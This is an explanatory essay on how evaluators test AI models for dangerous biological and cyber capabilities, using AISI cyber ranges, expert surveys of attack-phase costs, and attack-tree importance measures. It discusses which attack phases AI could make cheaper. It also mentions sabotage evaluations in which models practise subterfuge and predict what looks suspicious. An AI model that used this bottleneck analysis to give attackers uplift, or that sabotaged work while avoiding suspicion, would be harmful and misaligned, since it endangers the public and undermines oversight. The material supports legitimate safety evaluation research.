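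The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, published a proposal for designing tests around a *limit eval*, the hardest relevant test that developers could run in principle. For example, a model might guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. Developers would then design cheaper tests so that failing one is strong evidence that the model would also fail the limit eval. They would have to show this for each cheaper test, because a model could fail an easier test and still pass the limit eval.

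Any reassurance that a developer could take from the first results of the laboratory troubleshooting test lasted about two months. FutureHouse released the test in July 2024 as part of LAB-Bench. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on correcting laboratory instructions, close to the roughly 79% scored by human experts with internet access, according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*. Righetti had noted that the human experts could use tools and the original models couldn't, so the test conditions may explain some of the initial gap between them.

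Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, object to the rule more fundamentally. They argue that tests can establish the minimum a model can do but not the maximum. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the examples of a common type of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. The original failures mostly reflected how the researchers had used the model.

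Many safety plans also assume that models will develop weaker "precursor" abilities before dangerous ones, giving developers time to respond. Barnett and Thiergart argue that the two could appear together if the same improvement produces both. A model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might also learn enough from information in its instructions to succeed at all of them.

They accept that a model's failures can be informative about misuse if evaluators are better than attackers at getting results from it. Evaluators may outperform amateurs, especially if they can test versions of the model without safety training, but they may not outperform a state. They also lose much of their advantage if anyone can download the model. "Probably safe" is therefore a more reasonable conclusion about an amateur using this year's tools than about a government with years to experiment.

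### The dispute over tacit knowledge

A test of the limiting step is useful only if evaluators have identified that step correctly. Duvenaud (2024), in *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, describes how hard this was for his team at Anthropic, which was testing whether models could sabotage people's work. The team kept asking, "Are we even measuring the hard part of the skill?" One colleague thought the hard part of a large attack was waiting for the right moment, while another emphasised subterfuge and predicting what would look suspicious.

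In biology, many assessments have treated tacit knowledge as the hard part, assuming that a model can't teach a novice much of it in words. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that this belief, together with inadequate benchmarks, may create a false sense of security.

Brent and McKelvey start with a Norwegian extremist who did complex chemical work to build a bomb, and with past efforts to document how to produce infectious viruses. From these cases, they identify "elements of success" in technical projects that a language model can put into words. They then talked with three models from 2024, including ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and judged that the models gave accurate instructions and guidance for a demanding virological task. They conclude that models can already guide motivated people towards biological weapons.

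If they are right about tacit knowledge, evaluators have made the second mistake in the list above. Evaluators would be reassured when a model failed to provide hands-on skill, even though the need for that skill was a weaker obstacle than they thought. The model could still be dangerous because it helps with planning, choosing materials or working out why something failed.

The historical cases show that the barrier can be overcome, but they don't show how often it stops people, because those who give up often leave no record. If only one in 100 determined amateurs could do the work, someone would eventually succeed even though the barrier stopped the other 99. The Norwegian case is also about chemistry, and growing living material may pose different practical problems.

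The conversations are better evidence that models can produce good instructions than that novices can use them. Brent and McKelvey held the conversations themselves and could recognise an accurate answer. A novice might ask the wrong question or follow a plausible mistake. The strongest evidence against their conclusion is the laboratory trial of 153 novices, where people with models from 2025 were no more likely to complete the core tasks than people with only the internet. Brent and McKelvey first posted their paper in June 2025, before anyone had those results.

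But the trial doesn't show that tacit knowledge is the limiting step. It was too small to rule out a moderate benefit from AI, and many of the failures began with poor choices before any hands-on work. So Brent and McKelvey could be right that evaluators overestimated tacit knowledge as a barrier, even if they were wrong about how much the models of 2024 helped people overcome other barriers.

One proposal is to build new benchmarks that test whether models can guide people through each element of success. This would reduce dependence on a single named bottleneck. It would not settle the dispute by itself, because a benchmark of written advice doesn't measure whether a person can follow that advice.

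### A simulated attack with 32 steps

In cybersecurity, evaluators can build a whole network and see how far a model gets. AISI built The Last Ones, a *cyber range* (a simulated network for practising attacks) with about 20 machines and an attack sequence of 32 steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups these steps into nine milestones on the way to taking sensitive data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish.

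Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 steps and never finished. In April, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished three of its ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It was the first model to complete the range. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished three of ten attempts.

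The average number of steps finished gave some warning before the first completed attack, but it couldn't show how hard the remaining steps were. A model that got past one obstacle might find the rest easy.

Ordinary compounding could also make completion seem to arrive suddenly. Suppose every step is equally hard, with success probability p, and an attempt ends at the first failure. The expected number of completed steps is then

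p × (1 − p^32) / (1 − p)

An average of 16 steps corresponds to a 95.3% chance of success at each step, and about 22% of attempts would finish. An average of 22 steps corresponds to a 97.6% chance at each step, and about 46% would finish. Halving the failure rate at each step would double the rate of completed attacks, even if no single step was the bottleneck.

On this assumption, Opus 4.6 should have finished about two of its ten attempts. The chance of finishing none would be about 9%, which is weak evidence that its attempts tended to stop at particular obstacles. If every attempt had stopped just before step 17, for example, the average would also be 16 and none would finish. But the formula simplifies the real test, in which a model can retry a step until it uses up its text budget, and ten attempts aren't enough to settle the question.

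AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, followed the same path as Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as the older Opus 4.5. On AISI's separate tests of narrow cyber skills, however, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels.

GLM-5.2 may have been worse at sustaining a long operation, or it may have lacked a particular skill that the narrow tests didn't cover. AISI acknowledges that it can't tell which from a model's progress through the range. AISI also has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks, so it treats the ranges as weaker evidence for comparing models.

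Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models, reports in *CyScenarioBench* that many models do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to put them in order or recover from their own mistakes. Irregular concludes that tests of separate tasks underestimate risk, but for these models such tests would overestimate it by hiding a weakness. They would underestimate risk later, if a new model learned to combine the tasks while its scores on each one stayed the same.

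A test of the whole chain can also leave steps untested, because a model that gets stuck never reaches the later ones. In April, the first version of Mythos Preview failed AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which was designed to test attacks on the systems that control industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office network, so AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily show that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. Within about a month, a newer version completed the range in three of ten attempts, according to AISI, so it would have been a mistake to take the April result as evidence that industrial systems were beyond the model.

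### What the simulated networks leave out

Finishing The Last Ones doesn't show that a model could carry out the same attack in the real world. The model starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would have to obtain. AISI built weaknesses into the network and included no active defenders or defensive software. The test also doesn't penalize a model for setting off alerts.

These differences make retries much easier. A model that finishes three of ten attempts would have an 83% chance of finishing at least once in five independent tries. But in a real company, one failed attempt could warn the defenders and make the next one harder.

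AISI later tested whether stronger security would stop newer models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger protections and no deliberately planted attack route. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would complete it. But GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

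AISI's prediction suggests that even specialists who designed the obstacles overestimated how long they would hold. But a configuration error had given the models more initial access than AISI intended, so the attempts did not properly test whether the models could break in from outside. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards. The network ran automated protection, but Help Net Security notes that no person or AI system responded to the attack. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

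The UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks without human help. Many real networks have weaker security than the simulated one.

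A response from defenders is the most obvious obstacle these results leave untested. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, argue that relevant assessments now probably need active defenders, because simpler tests have become too easy for models. Such assessments are more expensive, and their results depend on the defenders' skill, so a model's failure against an excellent security team would give little reassurance to an organisation with a poor one.

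## Finding the limiting step by asking experts

Before evaluators can test the limiting step, they have to identify it, and one way is to ask people who do similar work for a living. In 2025, Google DeepMind asked ten security experts how much each phase of 13 past cyberattacks would cost to repeat. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey and the tests that followed from the company's search for bottlenecks.

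### From incident records to a list of candidates

The team began with more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat intelligence group had recorded in over 20 countries. From these and other incident records, they picked seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and attacks that overload a service with traffic. They favoured types that were common, did serious damage and seemed likely to benefit from AI.

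They then looked for the difficult stages in past attacks, using detailed reconstructions by Mandiant, a Google company that helps organisations recover from breaches. The resulting lists of bottlenecks were long. For malware, the team named five: writing the software, avoiding detection, getting it onto the target's systems, keeping it there and communicating with it. These cover most of the attack, so an evaluator with money for one good test still wouldn't know which stage to choose.

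Records of how attackers use AI can also point to the wrong stage, because people use a tool where it already helps. The traveller might ask an assistant a hundred questions about flights and none about visas, because its visa advice is useless. Anyone who read only those conversations would wrongly conclude that flights were the main obstacle to the trip.

### What 13 attacks would cost to repeat

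To compare the stages, the team recruited ten offensive security experts from Google, who attack computer systems, usually to find weaknesses before criminals do. The 13 attacks all took place in 2010 or later, and each caused or could have caused severe harm. They included Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, the WannaCry ransomware, the SolarWinds espionage campaign and the theft of personal data from Equifax.

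Each expert received detailed descriptions of two attacks, divided into the seven phases of Lockheed Martin's kill chain. For each phase, they estimated how many days a hypothetical attacker would have to work and how much money the attacker would spend directly. This attacker had the skills of a median security expert at Google and no AI tools. The experts gave their estimates as ranges and rated their own confidence.

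Two experts assessed each of seven attacks, and one expert assessed each of the other six. When two experts assessed an attack, each read the other's estimates and reasoning and could revise their own. When only one did, a second expert gave anonymous feedback.

The team converted days of work into money using a salary of $500,000, then calculated each phase's share of the total. They called a phase a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's resources.

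| Phase | What the attacker does | Mean share of resources | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | Prepares the malicious software | 35.9% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 19.2% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives | Steals data or causes damage | 17.6% | 5 |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to run the software | 9.8% | 4 |
| Delivery | Gets the software to the target | 8.3% | 4 |
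| Command and control | Directs the compromised machines | 6.4% | 3 |
| Installation | Secures lasting access | 3.2% | 2 |

The averages seem to cover every attack, since the seven shares add up to about 100%. One line in the paper suggests that each average covers only the attacks in which that phase was a bottleneck. That can't be right for the last four phases, because their averages are below 10% and a bottleneck phase has a share of at least 10%.

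Excluding SolarWinds lowers the share for actions on objectives from 17.6% to 11.0% and the phase's mean cost from $525,000 to $16,500. If the averages cover all 13 attacks, this phase must have taken about 97% of the resources in SolarWinds, and excluding that attack would raise weaponisation's share to about 39%.

By Amdahl's law, a model that made one phase of an attack free would save that phase's share of the total cost. In an attack with average cost shares, free exploitation would save about a tenth, so an attacker with a fixed budget could mount 11% more attacks. Free weaponisation would save over a third and allow 56% more attacks. Just halving the cost of weaponisation would save 18%, nearly twice as much as making exploitation free. This matters for choosing tests because Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues found that a lot of the emphasis in existing cyber evaluations is on exploiting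 flaws.

### Why a 10% cut-off catches too much

If all seven phases cost the same, each would make up about 14% of the total, so a 10% cut-off would label every phase a bottleneck even though none would hold attackers back more than the others. In the survey, the cut-off produced 34 labels across 13 attacks, an average of 2.6 per attack.

A phase that only just reaches the cut-off is barely a bottleneck. Removing its whole cost saves a tenth of the total, whereas making the fifth step certain in the five-step example raised the chance of success fiftyfold.

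The cut-off also depends on how finely the analyst divides the attack. If the team had split weaponisation into four equal parts, each would have taken 9% on average, and the phase with the largest share could have dropped off the list. The team avoided most of this problem by publishing the shares, which let readers calculate the savings themselves. A stricter cut-off of twice the equal share, or 29%, would select only weaponisation, based on the average figures.

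### Expensive phases and risky phases

A phase can take a lot of resources without stopping many attackers. For example, preparing software might take months but nearly always succeed, while another phase might take an afternoon but expose the attacker nine times out of ten. The survey's results would show the first phase as a bottleneck and could miss the second, because its questions were about resources and not the chance of failure.

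The study itself contains a hint of this. Based on Mandiant's records, the team listed keeping malware in place and communicating with it as bottlenecks. But the experts ranked the corresponding phases, installation and command and control, lowest in cost, with a combined share of less than 10%. These phases may cost little to attempt but be likely to give the attacker away, though the survey has no probabilities to test this explanation.

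The choice of past attacks makes such phases harder to identify. All 13 attackers got far enough to cause or threaten severe harm, and the experts estimated the cost of repeating what they had done. The sample leaves out attackers who gave up early or were caught within an hour. If installation stopped 95% of attackers, its estimated cost could still be low, because the experts would be judging only cases where the attacker got through. The historical cases in Brent and McKelvey's argument about tacit knowledge have the same weakness.

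The ranking also applies only to an attacker with the skills of a median expert at Google. A novice might find weaponisation impossible, or might buy finished software from a criminal market and skip most of the work. The team asked how little a sophisticated attacker might need for each phase, but published only one set of shares.

The ranking could change for attackers who don't pay the assumed salary. If the shares include direct expenses, a criminal group that pays its staff a tenth as much would spend a larger share of its budget on phases that require equipment or purchases.

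### The tests that followed

After identifying bottlenecks, the team chose 50 capture-the-flag challenges from Pattern Labs' unpublished library to test the relevant skills. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, allowed up to 30 commands per challenge, solved 11 of the 50: both of the simplest, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. In *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) concluded that the AI models of early 2025 were unlikely, in isolation, to give attackers breakthrough capabilities. Newer models have since completed entire simulated attacks.

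The team grouped the results by skill instead of by phase, so the match with the cost shares is only approximate.

| Skill tested | Solve rate | Nearest phases | Combined cost share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational security | 40% | Installation, command and control | 9.6% |
| Malware development | 30% | Weaponisation | 35.9% |
| Information gathering | 11% | Reconnaissance | 19.2% |
| Exploiting flaws | 6% | Exploitation, part of weaponisation | 9.8% for exploitation alone |
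| No matching group | – | Delivery, actions on objectives | 25.9% |

The model did best at operational security, which includes avoiding detection and hiding who is responsible. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues emphasise this result because existing evaluations often overlook these skills. A model with these skills would save an attacker little of the cost of an attack, because the phases closest to them account for only about a tenth of the total. But if defenders stop most attacks by detecting them, such a model could be more dangerous than one that saves months of programming. Cost shares can't show whether defenders do stop most attacks this way.

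Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a model removes a proportion of each phase's cost equal to its solve rate. Gemini 2.0 Flash would then reduce the total cost of an attack by about 17%. But writing code to exploit a flaw could count as weaponisation instead of exploitation, and if we use the 6% solve rate for weaponisation too, the saving falls to about 9%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how we categorise the work. It also assumes that solving three puzzles out of ten would save an attacker 30% of the work, which may not be true. The team's framework called for a single "cost differential score", but the paper reports solve rates and a colour-coded chart of potential savings.

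The solve rates are also based on few challenges. They are consistent with solving 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16, which add up to 11 of 50 if each challenge belongs to one group. One more success in information gathering would have doubled its solve rate from 11% to 22%.

### Delphi and IDEA

The team had experts review one another's estimates, a simple form of *structured elicitation*, which is a set procedure for collecting and combining judgements. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) write in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* that natural resource managers often rely on informal and largely untested procedures, despite evidence that structure improves judgements.

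The best-known procedure is the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. As Lorenz and Fritz (2026) describe it in *Scalable Delphi*, experts read the same briefing and independently give an estimate with written reasons. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the estimates and arguments, and the experts revise their answers, repeating the process until the answers settle. A study with three rounds typically takes three to four months, and a risk assessment of five American nuclear plants took several hundred experts multiple years.

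Experts can agree on a wrong answer. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) warns that a Delphi study supports a claim about expert consensus "and nothing stronger". Its model is Campbell's study, in which 20 security practitioners agreed over three rounds on ways to counter social engineering. The paper advises researchers to report how they defined an expert, how many people dropped out, when they had planned to stop and how they measured consensus.

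IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a newer version of Delphi that doesn't require consensus. Experts study the question and make a first estimate, discuss it with the group, and then make a second estimate. The discussion lets them share evidence and discover that they have understood a question differently. The researchers then combine the second estimates mathematically. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used IDEA to pick out emerging issues, and kept scores anonymous in both rounds so that peer pressure would not distort them.

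In IDEA, each expert usually gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies in the range. For example, an expert might be 80% confident that a phase takes between 10 and 60 days, with a best guess of 25. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), SaferAI's guide to its own method, treats such a range as the expert's uncertainty, not as the natural variation between attacks. An expert could be sure that a phase takes 25 days on average even if individual attacks take anywhere from 5 to 100.

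Researchers can check whether this confidence is justified by adding *calibration questions*, whose answers they already know. If an expert gives 15 ranges with 80% confidence in each, about 12 should contain the true value. If only six do, the expert is overconfident, and the researchers can widen that expert's ranges or give them less weight. *Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model* used 15 such questions in a study of how an oyster parasite spreads. Two specialists who helped write the questions could not join the panel because they knew the answers.

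A survey of attack costs could test its experts' judgment with questions drawn from records of penetration tests, in which companies pay people to attack their systems and often know how many hours the work took. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues don't describe any such calibration questions, so it's hard to tell whether their experts tend to underestimate some kinds of work.

### Two groups with the same evidence

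SaferAI tried IDEA on a single attack step, creating and deploying malware, in a pilot from March 2025. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked experts to imagine a criminal group attacking a large company. Professional forecasters put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%.

The experts looked at five tasks from the Cybench benchmark. The fastest human team had solved the easiest in 7 minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that task was the hardest its AI model could solve. They put the chance at 30% to 35% with the models of the time, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

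SaferAI had split the experts into two groups to keep the discussions manageable, and the groups reached different answers. On the fourth task, the three experts in group A who gave estimates started at 40%, 55% and 60% and ended between 55% and 60% after discussion. The two in group B started at 32% and 35% and both ended at 33%. Discussion brought the estimates within each group closer together but widened the gap between the groups' averages from 18 percentage points to 25.

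Group A thought that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware development involves many connected problems that isolated puzzles don't test. They therefore disagreed about whether the proxy task resembled the real step. The model multiplies the chance of success at this step by 2.3 on group A's final figures and by 1.3 on group B's. If SaferAI had convened only one group, it would have found near agreement and had no reason to suspect that equally qualified people would disagree.

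The groups were so small that the gap could partly reflect who happened to be in each one. Only seven experts answered every question, and SaferAI excluded the answers of two people who had misunderstood what it was asking. Participants had 15 minutes per task. Some felt inclined to raise their estimate each time because the tasks came in order of difficulty. They also wanted to know how strong the company's defences were and how long the criminals had, which the scenario didn't specify.

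### SaferAI's nine-expert panel

For the larger study that SaferAI published in December 2025, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine considered a ransomware attack on a small company, modeled with ten factors and five levels of AI capability. Each expert therefore made up to 50 estimates in each of two rounds, with an online workshop between the rounds.

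To reduce the work, the team did not ask about factors that already had at least an 85% chance of success. This was sensible, because such factors have a headroom of at most 1.18.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks became harder, while disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. Some of the difference may be mathematical, because a probability can't exceed 100% but the number of attackers has no such limit.

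This may be less encouraging than it seems for anyone looking for a limiting step. The chain formula uses probabilities, but experts can be close in percentage points and still disagree about how much a step matters. If one expert gives a step a 2% chance and another gives it 8%, they are only six points apart, but their estimates of its headroom are 50 and 12.5. For hard steps, researchers should therefore compare estimates as ratios.

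Murray and colleagues also measured whether each expert gave wider uncertainty ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average. Someone whose estimate is far from everyone else's has some reason to be less sure of it. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts hardly adjusted their ranges. This doesn't measure accuracy, because an outlier may be the only one who is right.

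Some individual answers were also odd. One expert estimated a factor at a third of its level without AI, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate at every level of AI capability. When the probabilities of the steps are multiplied together, a threefold error in one step makes the final result wrong by a factor of three, so a facilitator needs to ask about answers like these before combining them.

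### Mistakes that experts share

Adding more experts reduces their individual errors but not the errors they have in common. Suppose every expert has the same bias b, plus an individual error with standard deviation s. If the individual errors are independent, the typical error in the average of n experts is

√(b² + s²/n)

If experts share a bias of 10 percentage points and have individual errors of 20, a single expert's typical error is about 22 points. Averaging ten experts' estimates reduces it to 12, but even a thousand experts could not get it below 10, because averaging makes the estimate more precise without removing the shared bias.

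Colleagues at one company may share the same training, use the same tools and see the same kinds of attack. Google's experts might overestimate the difficulty of a phase because their employer defends against it unusually well. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* describes consulting diverse groups as best practice because members can bring different perspectives and question each other's reasoning. DeepMind could have added experts from other companies, criminal investigators or people who recover hospital systems after an attack.

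Research groups can also repeat one another's omissions. SaferAI started from DeepMind's list of attack types when it designed its scenarios, although its advisers expanded the list because a type such as phishing describes only one step of an attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adapted its diagram of the stages of a cyberattack from the DeepMind study. If a widely used list omits a step, later panels may never be asked whether that step matters.

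Some researchers now use language models as panel members, which is much cheaper but can make the problem worse. Lorenz and Fritz gave five fictional experts different professional backgrounds and had them estimate the factors in SaferAI's ransomware scenario. In the first round, experts running on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points per task, while the same expert running on different models differed by 4.8. After feedback, the gap between experts on the same model shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. Five fictional experts running on one model are therefore a poor substitute for five people with separate experience.

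Even a diverse panel can be wrong about the future if it relies on past attacks. DeepMind's experts assumed that the attacker had no AI, which gives a clear baseline but becomes outdated as attackers adopt AI. Suppose AI removes 80% of the cost of weaponisation and leaves the other phases unchanged. Weaponisation's share of the total cost would fall from 36% to about 10%, and reconnaissance would become the largest phase at 27%. Evaluators who kept testing weaponisation would no longer be testing the bottleneck. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues plan to update their analysis for this reason.

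*AI Security Priorities* (July 2026), a research agenda for the field, still listed analyzing capability bottlenecks among the basic projects researchers needed to do. It calls for them to identify which gaps limit attackers now and how AI could remove or shift those limits.

### Ways to check an expert's claim

Nobody knows what repeating SolarWinds would cost, so researchers can't check the experts' estimates against a known answer. Lorenz and Fritz propose two tests that any reliable source of estimates should pass. The source should be accurate on similar questions with known answers, and its estimates should change when relevant evidence changes. Lorenz and Fritz treat agreement with other experts as supporting evidence only, since experts can make the same mistake.

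Lorenz and Fritz applied these tests to panels of language models, asking them to predict how well AI agents had done on three cybersecurity benchmarks. With full information, panels running on GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about 5 percentage points on average. When the names of the agents and benchmarks were hidden, the predictions were little better than noise. This suggests that the panels used the evidence, though predicting benchmark scores accurately doesn't guarantee accurate predictions about criminals.

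Researchers could test human experts in the same way. They might give half of a panel a version of an attack in which the attacker already has most of the software. If these experts still assign a third of the cost to weaponisation, they are probably relying on its reputation for difficulty rather than the case they were given.

Some disagreements come from the wording of a question. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's study with language models, the estimates for ransom payments were far too low. The briefing gave both the share of victims who pay, 30%, and the average amount among those who do, $550,000. Most panel members had multiplied the two, although the question covered only victims who pay. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human experts' median.

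Estimates for separate steps should also be consistent with evidence about the whole chain. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares two figures for the chance of taking over a company network. Multiplying published estimates for each phase gives 8.4%, while Claude Mythos Preview's results on AISI's simulated network suggest 60%. Modest errors in the estimates for each phase could explain this sevenfold gap, because raising the chance of success in each of seven phases from 70% to 93% raises the overall chance from about 8% to 60%. The simulated network had no active defenders, though, so 60% may be too high for a real company, and the comparison doesn't show which figure is wrong.

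The strongest check on experts' estimates is an experiment that could prove them wrong. If weaponisation takes a third of the resources, giving a skilled team the finished software should cut the time it needs for a simulated attack by roughly a third. In past experiments, experts have erred in both directions. Forecasters overestimated how well novices with AI would do in the laboratory trial, and AISI underestimated how well new models would do on its hardest simulated network. Evaluators therefore can't correct for expert error by always adjusting estimates in the same direction.

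## Finding the limiting step with attack trees and sensitivity measures

The security experts in Google DeepMind's survey estimated what it would cost to repeat past attacks, each of which had followed one route. Someone planning a new attack can often choose between routes, so a step that blocks one may not matter if another is open. An *attack tree* is a diagram of these alternatives. With measures borrowed from nuclear engineering, an analyst can use it to calculate which step would raise the risk most if AI made it easy.

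### Opening a safe

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) explains the method with a thief who wants to open a safe. That goal goes at the top of the tree, and below it are four ways to reach it: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install the safe badly so that it's easy to open later. Some of these divide further. To learn the combination, the thief can find it written down or get it from the owner, for instance with a bribe.

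The four ways sit under an OR node, because any one of them is enough. Eavesdropping on the owner is an AND node, because the thief has to listen in and get the owner to say the combination. The analyst gives each entry at the bottom of the tree a value, then uses fixed rules to calculate the values of the nodes above.

| Value | AND node | OR node |
|---|---|---|
| Possible or impossible | Possible if everything below it is | Possible if anything below it is |
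| Cost | The sum of the costs below it | The lowest cost below it |
| Probability, if steps are independent | The product of the chances of success | 1 minus the product of the chances of failure |

In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the employer raised that person's pay enough that a bribe would have to be $80,000, the thief would switch to another method, presumably threats, which would cost $60,000. The raise would therefore add only $40,000 to the cost of the cheapest attack, even though it added $60,000 to the bribe.

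The same reasoning applies in reverse when AI makes a method cheaper. If AI halved the cost of the $60,000 method to $30,000, the attack would still cost $20,000, because the attacker could use the bribe instead. If AI cut the cost of that method to $10,000, the cost of the attack would halve. Evaluators could therefore measure a large saving on one route that doesn't make the attack any cheaper, because another route still costs less.

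Schneier also draws a tree for reading email encrypted with PGP, a popular program at the time. The tree contained much easier methods than breaking the encryption, such as guessing the passphrase, even though people worried about the length of PGP's encryption keys. A test of whether an AI system could break the encryption would have measured a step that attackers did not need.

### Fault trees and cut sets

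Attack trees are the security version of *fault trees*, which engineers use to trace an unwanted event back to the failures that could cause it. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) applies them to spacecraft and aircraft. The course notes *Fault Tree Analysis* use a bicycle as an example. Both wheels are spinning only if the front wheel and the rear wheel are each spinning, so those two events go under an AND node. A broken brake wire is a *basic event*, which the analyst doesn't divide further.

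Engineers then look for the tree's *minimal cut sets*, which *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis* defines as the minimal combinations of basic events that produce the event at the top. If any event is removed from the set, the rest are not enough. In an attack tree the top event is the attacker's success, so each minimal cut set is a complete route with no unnecessary steps. For example, cutting the safe open is a minimal cut set by itself, and listening in and getting the owner to say the combination together form another.

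To stop every attack in the tree, a defender has to block at least one step in each minimal cut set. A step that appears in all of them is especially useful to block, but it isn't necessarily the limiting step, because an attacker may already find it easy.

### Measuring the importance of a step

Suppose a harm requires step A and either step B or step C. An unaided attacker succeeds at A with probability 0.9, at B with probability 0.05 and at C with probability 0.10. The attacker can try both B and C, and the outcomes are independent. The probability of end-to-end success is

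P = A × (1 − (1 − B) × (1 − C)) = 0.9 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.90) = 13.05%

The minimal cut sets are A with B, and A with C. Engineers have several measures of how much each part of such a tree matters. *Birnbaum importance* is the probability of overall success if a step succeeds, minus the probability if it fails:

Birnbaum importance = P(if the step succeeds) − P(if the step fails)

*Risk achievement worth* compares the risk with a step certain to the present risk. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, defined measures of this kind for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to evaluate the safety functions of nuclear plants. In a power plant, the analyst assumes that a component has failed. In an attack tree, the analyst assumes that the attacker has succeeded at a step:

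Risk achievement worth = P(if the step is certain) / P(now)

| Step | Chance now | P if it fails | P if it is certain | Birnbaum importance | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0% | 14.5% | 0.145 | 1.11 |
| B | 0.05 | 9% | 90% | 0.81 | 6.9 |
| C | 0.10 | 4.5% | 90% | 0.855 | 6.9 |

Blocking A would stop every attack, but perfect AI help with A would multiply P by only 1.11. Perfect help with either B or C would multiply it by 6.9.

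Risk achievement worth suits the question of what AI help would change because it starts from what the attacker can already do. Birnbaum importance measures the whole difference in P between a step failing and succeeding, including any part the attacker can achieve without help. The two measures can therefore rank steps differently. If B and C each had a 50% chance of success, A would have the highest Birnbaum importance, at 0.75 compared with 0.45 for each of the others. But making A certain would multiply P by only 1.11, while making B certain would multiply it by 1.33.

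In a plain chain, risk achievement worth equals headroom, which is 1/p. With more than one route, 1/p can be much too high. For step B, 1/p is 20, but the risk achievement worth is 6.9 because attackers can already get through using C.

Risk achievement worth assumes that a step is certain to succeed. AI help rarely achieves that, so the measure is an upper limit on the effect of help with that step. For partial help, if nothing else in the tree changes, P rises by the increase in the step's chance of success multiplied by the step's Birnbaum importance. If a trial finds that a model raises the chance of success at B from 5% to 30%, P rises by 0.25 × 0.81, or about 20 percentage points, to 33%. An analyst could use risk achievement worth to choose which step to test and Birnbaum importance to interpret the result.

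The choice of measure affects which step looks most important. Haugen and Rausand's *Risk Assessment* covers six measures. According to the NRC's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, the most common in nuclear regulation are risk achievement worth and the Fussell-Vesely measure, which is roughly the share of present risk that would disappear if a component never failed. In the example, that share is 100% for A, 66% for C and 31% for B. This ranking helps a defender decide what to block, but an evaluator who used it to choose AI tests would start with A, the step where help matters least.

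### A missing branch

The calculation can go badly wrong if the analyst leaves out a route. Suppose the analyst overlooks step C and draws a tree with only A and B. P then appears to be 4.5%, and B appears to have a headroom of 20. The evaluators reasonably decide that B is the limiting step and build an excellent test for it.

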